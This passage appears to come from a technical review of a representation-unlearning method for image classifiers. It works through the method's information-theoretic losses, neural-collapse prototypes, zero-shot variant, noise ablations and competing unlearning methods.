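For the forget set, f has the opposite job: z′ should reveal nothing about the photograph it came from. Let X_f be a photograph drawn at random from the forget set. Almudévar and Ortega require

I(Z′;X_f) = 0

which makes Z′ and X_f independent. Someone who saw z′ could then identify the forgotten photograph behind it no better than by picking one at random. Unlike the condition on retained photographs, this one does depend on f. But the loss derived from it amounts to pulling the features of every forgotten photograph towards a single point, and its value stays above zero even when no information is left.

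### From the condition to an average distance

Written out, the information is

I(Z′;X_f) = E[ ln( p(z′|x_f) / p(z′) ) ]

Here p(z′) is the marginal distribution of the new features, meaning their distribution over the whole forget set. It is hard to compute, so the derivation brings in a chosen distribution r(z′), by the same steps as for the retention term:

I(Z′;X_f) = E[ D( p(z′|x_f) ‖ r(z′) ) ] − D( p(z′) ‖ r(z′) )

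Dropping the last term again gives an upper bound for any r. Poole and colleagues note that the bound is tight only when r equals the true marginal.

Almudévar and Ortega build r from the whole training set, retained and forgotten photographs together. They centre a Gaussian with variance 1 on each photograph's original features and average all these Gaussians. With 50,000 training photographs, r is a mixture of 50,000 Gaussians, and the KL divergence from a single Gaussian to such a mixture has no simple formula. Jensen's inequality gets around this. Applied to KL divergence, it states that the divergence from P to an average of distributions is at most the average of the divergences from P to each of them:

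D( P ‖ average of Q_x ) ≤ average of D( P ‖ Q_x )

Each divergence on the right is half a squared distance, as in the retention term. The forgetting loss is therefore

L_f = E[ ½‖z − f(z_f)‖² ]

where z_f holds the features of a random forgotten photograph and z the original features of a random photograph from the whole training set. Each training step estimates this average by pairing every photograph in the forget batch with every photograph in the reference batch, so two batches of 100 give 10,000 distances.

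### A pull towards the mean, plus a constant

According to the paper, the loss makes forgotten features match the aggregate statistics of the dataset, so that they become "indistinguishable from the general population". A line of algebra, which the paper does not include, shows that the loss matches only the mean.

Let μ be the mean of the original features over the whole training set, and V their total variance, which is the average squared distance from μ. For any fixed point a,

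E‖z − a‖² = ‖a − μ‖² + V

To see why, write z − a as (z − μ) + (μ − a) and expand the square. The cross term averages to zero because z − μ does. Putting f(z_f) in place of a gives

L_f = ½E‖f(z_f) − μ‖² + ½V

V depends only on the frozen encoder and the data, so f cannot change it. Training can only reduce the distance from the forgotten features to μ, and the loss is lowest when f maps every forgotten photograph to μ. The gradient with respect to a single output f(z_f) is f(z_f) − μ. The reference batch therefore only provides an estimate of μ, with some sampling error. Computing μ once and storing it would make the 10,000 distances unnecessary.

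If the forget set's features all collapsed onto μ, they would be easy to distinguish from those of other photographs. Features normally form clusters, roughly one per class, and μ lies somewhere between the clusters, probably where few photographs fall.

Because the head is linear, Wμ + b equals the class scores averaged over the whole training set. If every forgotten ship were mapped to μ, the head would assign them all to the class with the highest average score. Nothing in the loss prevents that class from being "ship", although with ten equally common classes the average scores are probably close together. For random forgetting, μ is the wrong target, because a retrained model would still recognise most of the forgotten cats as cats.

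### Why the value of the loss cannot certify forgetting

L_f cannot fall below the constant ½V, even if f destroys all information about the forget set. With 5,000 forgotten photographs, the true information I(Z′;X_f) is at most ln 5,000, or about 8.5 nats, the entropy of a random choice among 5,000. The constant exceeds this maximum once V is above 17, which for 512 features means an average variance of only 0.033 each. L_f is then larger than the information could ever be, so the bound is uninformative for every f.

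The floor can be far above the information. For example, a training set might have four photographs with two features each: a cat at (−2, 0), a dog at (2, 0), and two ships at (−1, 4) and (1, 4). The mean μ is (0, 2). The squared distances to it are 8, 8, 5 and 5, so V is 6.5 and the floor is 3.25 nats. Only two photographs are to be forgotten, so the information cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

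Because the bound holds for any r, we can remove the floor by choosing r to be a single Gaussian with variance 1 centred on μ. The divergence then has a closed form without Jensen's inequality, and the bound becomes ½E‖f(z_f) − μ‖². This is the forgetting loss minus ½V, so it has the same gradient and trains the same f, but it is zero when the forgotten features equal μ. Alemi and colleagues made nearly the same choice in their variational bottleneck, with the Gaussian centred on zero.

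Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) criticise that choice in *CLUB* because a fixed Gaussian can be far from the true marginal, which makes the estimate badly biased. Their bound needs no chosen marginal. It is the log-probability of each z′ given its own photograph minus its log-probability given an independently drawn photograph. They prove that this equals the true information if and only if the two variables are independent, so it too can reach zero. For Gaussians with variance 1, it equals the total variance of the transformed forget features around their own mean.

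The table compares these bounds, in nats, for four choices of f. The last column gives the true information when each feature of z′ has Gaussian noise of variance 1, as the derivation assumes.

| Where f sends the two ships | Forgetting loss L_f | One Gaussian at μ | CLUB | True information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.75 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Halfway to μ: (−0.5, 3) and (0.5, 3) | 3.88 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
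| Both to μ: (0, 2) | 3.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both to the midpoint of the ships: (0, 4) | 5.25 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

The loss alone does not show whether the information is gone. The information is zero at a loss of 3.25 and also at 5.25, even though 5.25 looks almost as bad as no unlearning.

The last row also shows a gap in the condition. Both ships now have identical features, so nobody can tell from z′ which ship it came from. But those features are in the middle of the ship region, so the head will presumably still classify both as "ship". X_f ranges only over the forget set, so the condition concerns only which forgotten photograph produced z′, not whether the photograph is in the forget set. After class forgetting, a model could satisfy the condition perfectly and still recognise every ship.

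Accuracy on ships falls because of the pull towards μ, which comes from the choice of r. A Gaussian centred on the midpoint of the ships would give an equally valid bound on the same quantity, but would train f to gather the ships where they already are. In the retention term too, the chosen distribution, rather than the condition, determines what f learns.

A tighter version of the paper's bound would have made things worse. Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, get a tighter bound for mixtures by averaging the exponentials e^(−D) instead of the divergences and taking minus the logarithm of the result, so that distant components hardly count. Applied to the paper's mixture in the example above, this gives 2.99 nats when both ships are at μ, a little below 3.25, and 1.26 when the ships are unchanged. Training on this bound would favour leaving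 the ships roughly where they are, because r includes Gaussians centred on them. The use of Jensen's inequality in the paper's derivation gives distant photographs equal weight, which turns the loss into a pull towards the overall mean.

### Where the forgotten class goes in two dimensions

Almudévar and Ortega illustrate the method on an artificial dataset with six classes and ten input features. In the first two features, the class centres are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 5, and in the other eight they differ only by small random offsets. Each class has 250 training points scattered around its centre with variance 1 in every feature. A two-layer encoder compresses the ten inputs into two features, in which straight lines can separate the six classes.

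With retained data, the forgotten class merges into its neighbours. The zero-shot setting gives a similar result but distorts the retained clusters slightly more.

The forgetting loss on its own would move the cluster to the overall mean, which in a ring of six equal classes is the empty centre. The difference is probably because the cluster stopped partway. If the learned features keep the ring of the inputs, a cluster moving straight from the forgotten class's position to the centre crosses the line between its two neighbours exactly halfway there. It would end up between them if the rest of the training loss, or a limited f, stopped it at about that point. However, the encoder may have arranged the classes differently, and the paper reports no distances.

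The outcome is better than if the forgetting loss had reached its minimum, because a retrained model also has to assign the forgotten class to one of the others, probably a nearby one. But the evidence is a plot of one artificial dataset, which does not show that forgotten photographs end up in sensible places when there are 512 features.

### Noise that the network does not add

All the information values in the table assume the Gaussian noise used in the derivation, but the real network does not add this noise. The bound in Representation Unlearning therefore applies to a hypothetical noisy version of the network. But the encoder in the bottleneck of Alemi and colleagues is random, so their bound applies to what the network outputs.

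Without the noise, z′ identifies the photograph if f gives 5,000 forgotten photographs 5,000 different feature vectors. I(Z′;X_f) is then the full 8.5 nats, however close together the vectors lie. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain that in a deterministic network with activation functions such as tanh, the information between a discrete input and any hidden layer equals the entropy of the input for almost all weights. With continuous inputs, it is infinite. Training cannot reduce either value. Earlier researchers had reported that this information falls during training, but they had sorted the activations into coarse bins. Goldfeld and colleagues show that the binned figure measures how tightly the features cluster.

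Suppose f shrinks the distance between each ship and μ by a factor of 1,000. In the four-photograph example, the bound with one Gaussian drops to 0.0000025 nats. Despite this apparently near-perfect forgetting, anyone who receives z′ can recover the original features by subtracting μ, multiplying by 1,000 and adding μ back. Rounding would introduce little error, because ordinary 32-bit numbers hold about seven significant digits.

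This particular f would also shrink the retained features, so the retention term would rule it out. But no invertible f removes any information, by the data-processing inequality applied in both directions. A linear f, Az + c, is invertible whenever the matrix A is. Training can start with A as the identity, and almost all matrices are invertible, so the trained A is almost certainly invertible too. The main experiments with retained data use a linear f, so the layer most likely removed no information in the strict sense.

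*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, supports the same conclusion. It calls two representations similar if each holds all the information about the input that the other holds, and proves that similar representations are equally informative for every task that depends only on the input. Any invertible f makes Z and Z′ similar by this definition, so they are equally informative about whether the input is a ship.

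A hidden layer can lose information. If it replaces negative values with zero, it may map two different feature vectors to the same output, and no later step can separate them.

Another way to make the bound true is to actually add the noise to z′. Goldfeld and colleagues interpret the information that passes through Gaussian noise as roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable. The noise would therefore hide differences between ships that f had already squeezed together. It would also disturb the representations of retained photographs, since f has no input indicating which set a photograph belongs to. Some networks remain accurate with a fair amount of noise. Goldfeld and colleagues trained classifiers of handwritten digits with noise in the hidden layers. The deterministic network made about 50 errors on the validation set, compared with about 51 when the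 noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, 86 at 0.2, and about 2,200 at 0.5. How much noise a ResNet could take without losing accuracy would depend on the scale of its features.

### What a limited reader can extract

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited ability, which can be unrealistic. An encrypted message, for example, holds as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, but only for a reader with unlimited time to break the code. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use this example in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* to motivate a measure that depends on the reader's ability.

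They start by fixing a *predictive family* 𝒱, the set of prediction rules that the reader may use. Each rule takes the features and returns a probability for every label. H_𝒱(Y|Z) is the lowest average of −log(probability given to the true label) that any rule in the family achieves. H_𝒱(Y|∅) is the lowest average without access to the features. The *usable information* is the improvement:

I_𝒱(Z→Y) = H_𝒱(Y|∅) − H_𝒱(Y|Z)

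Usable information is never negative, because the reader must always have the option of ignoring the features. If the family contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. For linear rules that predict a number instead of a label, it equals the amount of variance that a linear regression explains.

In the earlier example, a single feature is on for 80 per cent of ships and 20 per cent of other photographs. Suppose the reader can either use one fixed head, which gives "ship" a probability of 0.8 when the feature is on and 0.2 when it is off, or make a constant guess. The usable information is 0.278 bits, the same as the mutual information. If f swaps "on" and "off", the head's average loss rises from 0.722 to 1.92 bits. The constant guess has a loss of only 1 bit, so the reader does better to ignore the feature, and the usable information falls to zero. A reader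 who can train a new head still gets 0.278 bits.

So f can suppress what a particular head extracts without removing any information. An invertible linear f does not even hide the forget set from all linear heads. If a head with weights W detects ships from z, a head with weights WA⁻¹ and a suitably adjusted bias detects them equally well from z′. Such an f therefore does not change the usable information for the family of all linear heads. It can reduce usable information only for heads whose weights are fixed or limited in size. If A shrinks one direction by a factor of 1,000, a head needs weights 1,000 times larger in that direction to compensate.

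The original head has fixed weights, and the usual accuracy measures are computed from its outputs. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) formalises the same separation between outputs and hidden features for language models. It derives an upper bound on the information visible in the output, and this bound can be made very small by making the final stage of the model insensitive to the unwanted knowledge. It also derives a lower bound on the information in the hidden features, which depends only on the earlier layers and stays above zero whatever the final stage does. In Representation Unlearning, f and the head together correspond to the final stage.

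Mutual information is hard to estimate when there are hundreds of features, which makes it impractical for checking a model. Xu and colleagues prove that an auditor can estimate usable information from samples if the family is simple enough, with an error that typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. But the auditor must choose the family, and a low estimate for one family doesn't guarantee a low estimate for another. Xu and colleagues tested this on three fairness datasets, using features trained to hide a sensitive attribute from one type of neural network. The features hid it well from networks of that type, but networks of other types could usually extract more information about it.

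## Forgetting without access to retained data

Both loss terms use retained photographs, but a company that receives a deletion request may no longer have its training data. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, point out that some providers limit how long data can be accessed or charge for each use, that public datasets can disappear, and that storing a copy of all the data is expensive. Foster, Fogarty and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning*, add that developers may not have thought about unlearning when they built the model.

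Researchers use "zero-shot" for two different settings. Chundawat and colleagues use it to mean that a method has no training data, only the trained model and the names of the classes to forget. *Jellyfish* (2026), on unlearning in federated learning (where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data), describes the setting the same way. Foster and colleagues and Almudévar and Ortega also allow access to the forget set. *Synthetic Forgetting without Access* (2025) deals with the reverse case, in which the forget set is unavailable but a few retained examples are available.

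The zero-shot version of Representation Unlearning needs the frozen encoder, the forget set with its labels, the head's weight matrix W, and the number of training examples in each class. It does not use the head's bias b, and leaving it out matters.

### Neural collapse

The idea of using W in place of data comes from Papyan, Han and Donoho's *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They trained three types of network on seven image datasets and continued training after the networks classified nearly all the training data correctly. In this late phase, the features and the head settled into a simple geometric pattern that the researchers named *neural collapse*.

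Let m_c be the average feature vector of class c, and w_c the row of W that produces that class's score. Subtracting the overall mean μ from m_c gives the centred class mean, m_c − μ. The pattern has four properties, which apply more and more closely as training continues:

- NC1: the features of every training photograph in a class gather at m_c.
- NC2: the centred class means have equal lengths and are as far apart in angle as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C−1).
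- NC3: the weight vectors w_c become proportional to the centred class means.
- NC4: the head picks the class whose mean is nearest to the photograph's features.

With three classes, the cosine between any two centred class means is −1/2, so they are 120 degrees apart and form an equilateral triangle. For example, the centred means could be (0, 2) for cats, (−1.73, −1) for dogs and (1.73, −1) for ships. Each class's weight vector points in the same direction as its mean, but the weight vectors can have any common length. If they are half as long as the means, they are (0, 1), (−0.87, −0.5) and (0.87, −0.5).

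The triangle's centre, μ, can be anywhere in the plane. If μ is (6, 2), every cat has the features (6, 4), every dog (4.27, 1) and every ship (7.73, 1). The weight vectors stay the same wherever the triangle is, and the biases compensate for its position. Papyan and colleagues derive this for a head trained with squared error on fully collapsed features. Apart from a constant shared by all classes, the bias for class c is −w_c·μ, so the head in effect subtracts μ from the features before comparing them with the weights. In the example, the biases are −2 for cats, 6.20 for dogs and −4.20 for ships.

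### From class counts to prototypes

The zero-shot version first works out how common each class is among the retained photographs. It does this by subtracting the forget set's class counts from those of the whole training set. Suppose the training set has 100 photographs:

| | Cats | Dogs | Ships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Random forget set | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
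| Retained after random forgetting | 46 | 26 | 18 | 90 |
| Retained after forgetting ships | 50 | 30 | 0 | 80 |

After random forgetting, the retained frequencies are 51.1, 28.9 and 20 per cent. After forgetting the ships, they are 62.5, 37.5 and zero.

These counts hardly mattered in the experiments, because CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet all have classes of equal size. Papyan and colleagues also used equal classes, and trimmed three of their datasets to get them. A company with classes of very unequal size would have more need of the counts, but there is less evidence that a network trained on such data collapses in the way described.

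Next, the method needs a *prototype*, a single vector that stands in for all the features of a class. Almudévar and Ortega use the weight vector w_c. Their derivation follows the one for retained data but conditions on a photograph's label instead of the photograph itself, and centres the chosen distribution r on w_c. With real features z, each retained photograph of class c would then contribute ½‖f(z) − w_c‖², which would pull all cats to one point. But the zero-shot setting has no retained features to put in, so they also replace z with w_c. The retention loss becomes

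L_r = ½ Σ p_r(c) · ‖w_c − f(w_c)‖²

where the sum runs over the classes and p_r(c) is the retained frequency of class c. The loss is zero if f leaves every retained prototype where it is. After class forgetting on CIFAR-10, f therefore has to keep nine vectors fixed instead of 45,000.

The forgetting loss still uses real features z_f from the forget set. Its reference distribution is now a mixture with one Gaussian per class, centred on that class's prototype and weighted by p(c), the frequency of the class in the whole training set. Jensen's inequality again turns the divergence into an average of squared distances:

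L_f = E[ ½ Σ p(c) · ‖w_c − f(z_f)‖² ]

As in the version with retained data, this equals a constant plus half the squared distance to a single point, w̄ = Σ p(c)·w_c. This point is the weighted average of all the prototypes, including that of the forgotten class. With 50 cats, 30 dogs and 20 ships and the weights above, w̄ is (−0.09, 0.25).

If the classes are equally common and neural collapse is complete, w̄ is the zero vector, because the weight vectors are proportional to the centred class means, which sum to zero. The zero-shot version therefore pulls the representations of forgotten photographs towards zero, whereas the version with retained data pulls them towards μ.

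### Prototypes in the wrong place

The substitution assumes that features lie near the weight vectors, but neural collapse implies this only after subtracting μ and rescaling. The following calculation uses the published definitions but is not a published criticism.

In the example with μ at (6, 2), suppose the three classes are equally common and we want to forget ships. The retention loss is zero if f leaves (0, 1) and (−0.87, −0.5) in place, and the forgetting loss is minimal if f sends the ships to the origin. Exactly one linear f meets both conditions. The table shows its effect on the real photographs.

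| | Real features | Prototype | Real features after f | Head's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (6, 4) | (0, 1) | (1.73, 3.45) | dog |
| Dogs | (4.27, 1) | (−0.87, −0.5) | (0, 0.45) | dog |
| Ships | (7.73, 1) | (0.87, −0.5) | (0, 0) | dog |

Both losses are at their minimum, but the model now classifies every photograph as a dog. The retention loss fixes f at two points where there are no photographs, and the real cats and dogs move more than half as far as the ships do. If retained data were available, a linear f could keep the real cats and dogs exactly in place and send the ships to μ, where all three scores are equal.

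The original head also misclassifies the cat prototype (0, 1), giving "cat" a score of −1 and "dog" a score of 5.70. At the origin, the scores equal the biases, so the head assigns a forgotten photograph that ends up there to the class with the largest bias.

Real networks have many more than two features, which can make the problem less severe. With 512 features, μ can be orthogonal to all the centred class means. All the biases are then equal, the head assigns each prototype to the correct class, and it scores all classes equally at the origin. But the real photographs still share the offset μ, which the prototypes lack, so the retention loss does not restrict what f does to that offset.

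The networks that Almudévar and Ortega tested have such an offset. Their last step before averaging replaces negative numbers with zero, so no feature can be negative. But under complete collapse, any two weight vectors have a negative inner product, so at most one prototype could have no negative entries. The rest would be vectors that no photograph can produce.

In practice the damage was much smaller than in the example. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the retained classes was 93.2 per cent after zero-shot unlearning, about the same as before. This is most likely because f stays close to the identity, since the forgetting loss has a weight of only 0.001. The retained photographs may therefore stay in place partly because f changes little, not because the prototypes hold them there.

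A better set of prototypes seems to be within reach. In a fully collapsed network, the retained class means follow from the forgotten class's mean and the head:

m_cat = m_ship + s · (w_cat − w_ship)

Only the scale s is unknown, and it can be computed from the head's scores. In the example, "ship" scores 3 points more than "cat" at m_ship, and each unit of s accounts for (w_ship − w_cat)·w_ship = 1.5 of those points. So s is 2, and the formula gives (6, 4), the true position of the cats. This calculation uses the bias, which the zero-shot algorithm leaves out.

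Estimating the class prototypes is even simpler for random forgetting, because the forget set contains photographs from every class. Ten per cent of CIFAR-10 is about 500 photographs per class, and averaging their features by label gives a good estimate of each class mean. But the prototypes would then come from the photographs that the model is supposed to forget.

The collapse assumption that justifies the prototypes creates a more fundamental problem for random forgetting. If collapse were complete, a forgotten photograph of a cat and a retained one would have identical features, so f could not move one without moving the other. In real networks, f can distinguish them only by the variation that remains within each class.

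### How far the tested networks had collapsed

Neural collapse is a matter of degree. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that its features appear before the late phase of training and then strengthen gradually. Almudévar and Ortega measured it in their three networks before unlearning:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC1: spread within classes relative to between them (0 is complete collapse) | 0.21 | 2.08 | 7.86 |
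| NC3: alignment of weights with class means (higher is better) | 0.819 | 0.746 | 0.701 |
| NC4: agreement between the head and the nearest-mean rule | 99.96% | 99.08% | 93.55% |
| Training accuracy lost by using the nearest-mean rule | 0.04 points | 0.90 points | 6.43 points |

All four measures get worse from CIFAR-10 to Tiny ImageNet. Almudévar and Ortega conclude that the prototypes are nearly exact on CIFAR-10 but less so on Tiny ImageNet, which limits how well the zero-shot version can preserve accuracy. *POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which also bases a forget-only method on neural collapse, similarly finds that using the forget set alone is less effective when classes are weakly separated.

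The conclusion about CIFAR-10 relies mostly on NC4, which compares the head with a rule that picks the nearest real class mean. A high value suggests that the class means would make good prototypes, but it does not show that the weight vectors lie near those means. The last two rows are also nearly redundant, because the original networks classify practically all their training photographs correctly, so almost every disagreement with the nearest-mean rule is a mistake by that rule.

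NC3, the measure that concerns the weights, is the least reassuring. If it is the average cosine, as its scale suggests, the weight vectors point about 35 degrees away from the centred class means on CIFAR-10 and about 46 degrees away on Tiny ImageNet. Gao and colleagues measure the same alignment as the distance between the two vectors after scaling each to length 1, so a perfect match gives zero. A cosine of 0.819 corresponds to a distance of 0.60.

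Even perfect values would not rule out the offset problem. The three-class example has an NC1 of zero, a cosine of 1, complete agreement between the head and the nearest-mean rule, and no loss of accuracy, but its prototypes are in the wrong place. NC3, as Papyan and colleagues define it, subtracts μ and ignores length, so it cannot detect either error. A direct test would measure the distance from each w_c to the real class mean m_c and compare it with the distance between classes.

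*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that a ResNet-18 whose features collapse on the CIFAR-10 training data need not show the same collapse on test data. A single point per class also describes new photographs less well than training photographs, and the transformation layer has to handle new photographs after deployment.

### Adding noise to the prototypes

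Almudévar and Ortega tested how much the method depends on good prototypes by adding Gaussian noise to them and repeating the unlearning. The table gives test accuracy after class forgetting, averaged over five runs, with retained classes first and forgotten classes second.

| Standard deviation of the noise | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2% / 6.4% | 70.1% / 0.6% | 54.6% / 1.1% |
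| 0.1 | 91.9% / 0.1% | 68.4% / 0.4% | 52.9% / 1.7% |
| 0.2 | 83.5% / 0.8% | 64.3% / 1.0% | 49.3% / 3.5% |
| 0.3 | 71.5% / 1.4% | 59.4% / 1.7% | 44.2% / 6.0% |

At the highest noise level, accuracy on the retained classes falls by about 22 points on CIFAR-10 and about 10 points on each of the other datasets. Almudévar and Ortega call this graceful degradation because forgetting still works while accuracy on the retained classes drops. That description fits CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but on Tiny ImageNet forgetting also gets somewhat worse, with accuracy on the forgotten classes rising from 1.1 to 6.0 per cent.

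It makes sense that forgetting is more robust than retention. The forgetting loss uses the real features of the forgotten photographs and pulls them towards an average of all the prototypes, where independent errors partly cancel out. The retention loss relies on each prototype separately.

If the noise applies to each of the 512 entries separately, a standard deviation of 0.3 displaces a prototype by about 6.8, and even 0.1 displaces it by about 2.3. How severe a test this is depends on the lengths of the weight vectors, so it can vary between networks at the same noise level. The test also covers only random errors that differ between classes, and not a missing offset, which is the same for every class and would not average out.

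Random forgetting reduced accuracy on the retained training photographs most on CIFAR-10, from 98.8 to 38.3 per cent at the highest noise level, compared with 99.9 to 89.6 on CIFAR-100 and 98.5 to 78.8 on Tiny ImageNet. The success rate of a membership inference attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 55.3 to 48.2 per cent, which Almudévar and Ortega count as strong privacy. But a network that misclassifies most of its training photographs is of little use, even if it gives an attacker little to go on. The noise also moved the attack's success rate further from the usual standard, a retrained model, against which the attack succeeded 54.2 per cent of the time.

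### Other substitutes for retained data

Chundawat and colleagues proposed two methods that create artificial images. The simpler one, now usually called EMMN (error-minimising and error-maximising noise), starts with random noise for each class and adjusts the pixels over 400 steps. The adjustments make the original model as confident as possible in a retained class, or make its error as large as possible for a forgotten class. Further training on both kinds of image is supposed to damage the model's performance on the forgotten class and preserve it on the others.

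The artificial images were poor substitutes for photographs, since an image can get a high score for "cat" without resembling a cat. When Chundawat and colleagues removed one CIFAR-10 class from a small convolutional network, accuracy on the retained classes fell from 84.05 to 20.48 per cent, and accuracy on the forgotten class was still 5.11 per cent.

Their other method, gated knowledge transfer (GKT), trains a new network (the student) from random weights, using the original model as the teacher. A third network, the generator, turns random numbers into artificial images and learns to produce images on which the teacher's and student's predictions differ. The student learns to match the teacher on these images. A filter discards any image that the teacher gives a probability of 0.01 or more of belonging to a forgotten class, so the student should learn only the retained classes.

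With the same small network and one forgotten class, GKT kept 81.97 per cent accuracy on the retained classes and had zero on the forgotten one. But with a small ResNet, accuracy on the retained classes fell from 84.83 to 56.83 per cent. The filter also needs careful tuning, because with a threshold of 0.1 the generator eventually produced no images that passed, and training stalled.

Training for too long can also cause accuracy on the forgotten class to rise again. Once the student has learned the retained classes, it disagrees with the teacher mainly about the forgotten one, so the generator mostly produces images of that class, and enough information can get past the filter for the student to relearn it. Chundawat and colleagues therefore report the version of the student with the highest retained accuracy among those with zero accuracy on the forgotten class. Choosing that version requires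 real photographs from both the retained and forgotten classes, which a company in the strict zero-shot setting would not have, so the published results are probably better than such a company could expect.

Foster and colleagues criticise EMMN and GKT as slow, hard to scale and able to forget only whole classes. GKT has this last limitation because its filter uses class probabilities, which cannot separate a cat image to be forgotten from the cat images to be kept.

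Boundary Shrinking uses no substitute data. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Boundary Unlearning* that a retrained model tends to place photographs of a forgotten class at the edges of other classes. To imitate this, they change each forgotten photograph in the direction that most increases the original model's error, and use the class the model then assigns it as its new label. They then train the network briefly on the unaltered forgotten photographs with their new labels. If the forgotten class is ships, a ship that looks a little like an aeroplane is relabelled as an aeroplane, and another ship may be relabelled as a lorry.

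This gives each forgotten photograph its own target, which is closer to what a retrained model does than moving them all to one average point. On CIFAR-10, it cut accuracy on the forgotten class's training photographs from 99.92 to 5.94 per cent, while test accuracy on the retained classes fell only from 84.83 to 83.13 per cent. But the loss has no term to protect the retained classes, so the method relies on a small learning rate and on the new labels being near the old ones. Foster and colleagues also report that it scales poorly with the size of the network and the images.

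Foster and colleagues' own method, JiT (Just in Time), adds random noise to each forgotten photograph and trains the network to change its output as little as possible in response, so it doesn't choose a new label either. They reason that if a prediction varies smoothly around a photograph, it could have come from similar examples, whereas a sharp change suggests that the network memorised that particular photograph. Forgetting a photograph in the middle of its class should therefore change the network little, while forgetting an unusual one near a boundary should change it more. JiT therefore suits random forgetting better than a pull towards a common centre does.

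More recent work again creates substitute data, this time using adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to change a model's prediction. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (2025) uses them to approximate the missing retained data. It also restricts the update to a chosen subspace so that unlearning does not harm the model's performance on the retained data, then uses estimates of each example's influence to improve the result. Adversarial examples are inputs, so the encoder turns them into features that include the offset μ. The transformation layer could use these features as anchors too, but this would require generating the examples first.

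## How the two terms trade off, and what was measured

Both versions of Representation Unlearning train f on one loss, the weighted sum of the two terms:

L = L_r + β·L_f

Almudévar and Ortega set β to 0.001 in all their main experiments. L_r is an average over retained photographs and L_f is an average over forgotten ones, so β sets the relative weight of the two sets regardless of their sizes. With 45,000 retained photographs and 5,000 forgotten ones, each retained photograph counts about 111 times as much as each forgotten one.

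When f is linear and retained data are available, training amounts to a weighted linear regression. The target is a photograph's own feature vector if it is retained and the overall mean μ if it is forgotten. This regression has an exact solution, so a company could compute the best f without gradient steps. Two special cases show what this f does. Their solutions follow from the paper's loss by short calculations but do not appear in the paper.

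### A forgotten class at a single point

Suppose every ship has the same feature vector p, and let r and Σ be the mean and covariance matrix of the retained features. How far f moves the ships depends on their *Mahalanobis distance* m from the retained features:

m² = (p − r)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (p − r)

With one feature, m is the number of standard deviations between p and the retained mean. With several features, it is the largest such number along any direction in feature space. So m can be large even if there is only one direction in which the ships are far from the retained mean and the retained photographs vary little.

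With a single feature, we can calculate how much moving the ships also moves the retained photographs. Let the retained features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and put the ships at m. Of the linear functions that move the ships by v, the one with the smallest mean squared movement of the retained photographs moves each z by v·(1 + mz)/(1 + m²). This equals v at z = m, and the mean squared movement of the retained photographs is v²/(1 + m²).

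The same result holds with any number of features. Writing h = 1 + m², the loss is, apart from a constant,

½‖v‖²/h + ½β‖p + v − μ‖²

and it is lowest at

v = βh/(1 + βh) · (μ − p)

The fraction in front is how much of the way to μ the ships travel. With β = 0.001, it takes these values:

| m | h | Share of the way the ships move | Typical movement of retained photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101 | 9% | 0.9% |
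| 30 | 901 | 47% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 10,001 | 91% | 0.9% |

The last column is the root mean square movement as a percentage of the ships' original distance from μ. It does not exceed √β/2, or 1.6 per cent, for any m.

A looser limit applies to the best f of any kind, including one with hidden layers. The identity has no retention loss, so the best f's retention loss can't exceed what it saves on the weighted forgetting term. The typical movement of retained photographs is therefore at most √β, or 3.2 per cent, of the forgotten photographs' typical distance from μ, which is a good reason to expect the retained classes to survive.

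It is less clear that the model will stop answering "ship". The head is linear, so moving a ship's representation 91 per cent of the way to μ gives it scores that are 9 per cent its own and 91 per cent the training set's average. If "ship" was 10 points ahead, 0.9 points of that lead remain. Another class wins only if its average score over the training set is about 1 point higher than that of "ship". At m = 30, the gap would have to be about 11 points. Such gaps are unlikely when all classes are equally common, so f has to move the ships almost all the way to μ to change the answer.

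The paper does not report m for its networks. If neural collapse were complete, m would be infinite and f would move the ships all the way to μ. Real features scatter around their class means, so m is finite and the single-point formula is approximate.

### A forget set drawn at random

A random sample of the training photographs has the same distribution of features as the rest, apart from chance differences. Both terms then average over the same distribution, and each feature vector z contributes

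½‖z − f(z)‖² + ½β‖f(z) − μ‖²

This is lowest at

f(z) = (z + βμ)/(1 + β)

With β = 0.001, f moves every photograph, forgotten or retained, 0.1 per cent of the way to μ. No other function achieves a lower loss, because f minimises the loss separately at every z. Hidden layers can therefore lower the loss only by fitting chance differences between the two samples.

The class scores also move 0.1 per cent of the way to their averages, so a 10-point lead shrinks to about 9.99. A membership inference attack that relies on the model's confidence should work as well as it did before unlearning.

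By contrast, a request to delete one typical photograph would lower the model's confidence but seldom change its answer. Averaged over the retained photographs, m² equals the number of features, so with 512 features a typical photograph has an m of about 23. If such a photograph were the whole forget set, the single-point formula would move it about a third of the way to μ. Almudévar and Ortega did not test forget sets of one photograph, the size of an individual deletion request.

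### Results for class forgetting

The experiments used the three datasets and networks described earlier, with five random seeds. For class forgetting, Almudévar and Ortega removed 1 of the 10 classes in CIFAR-10, 5 of the 100 in CIFAR-100 and 10 of the 200 in Tiny ImageNet. For random forgetting, they removed 10 per cent of the training photographs.

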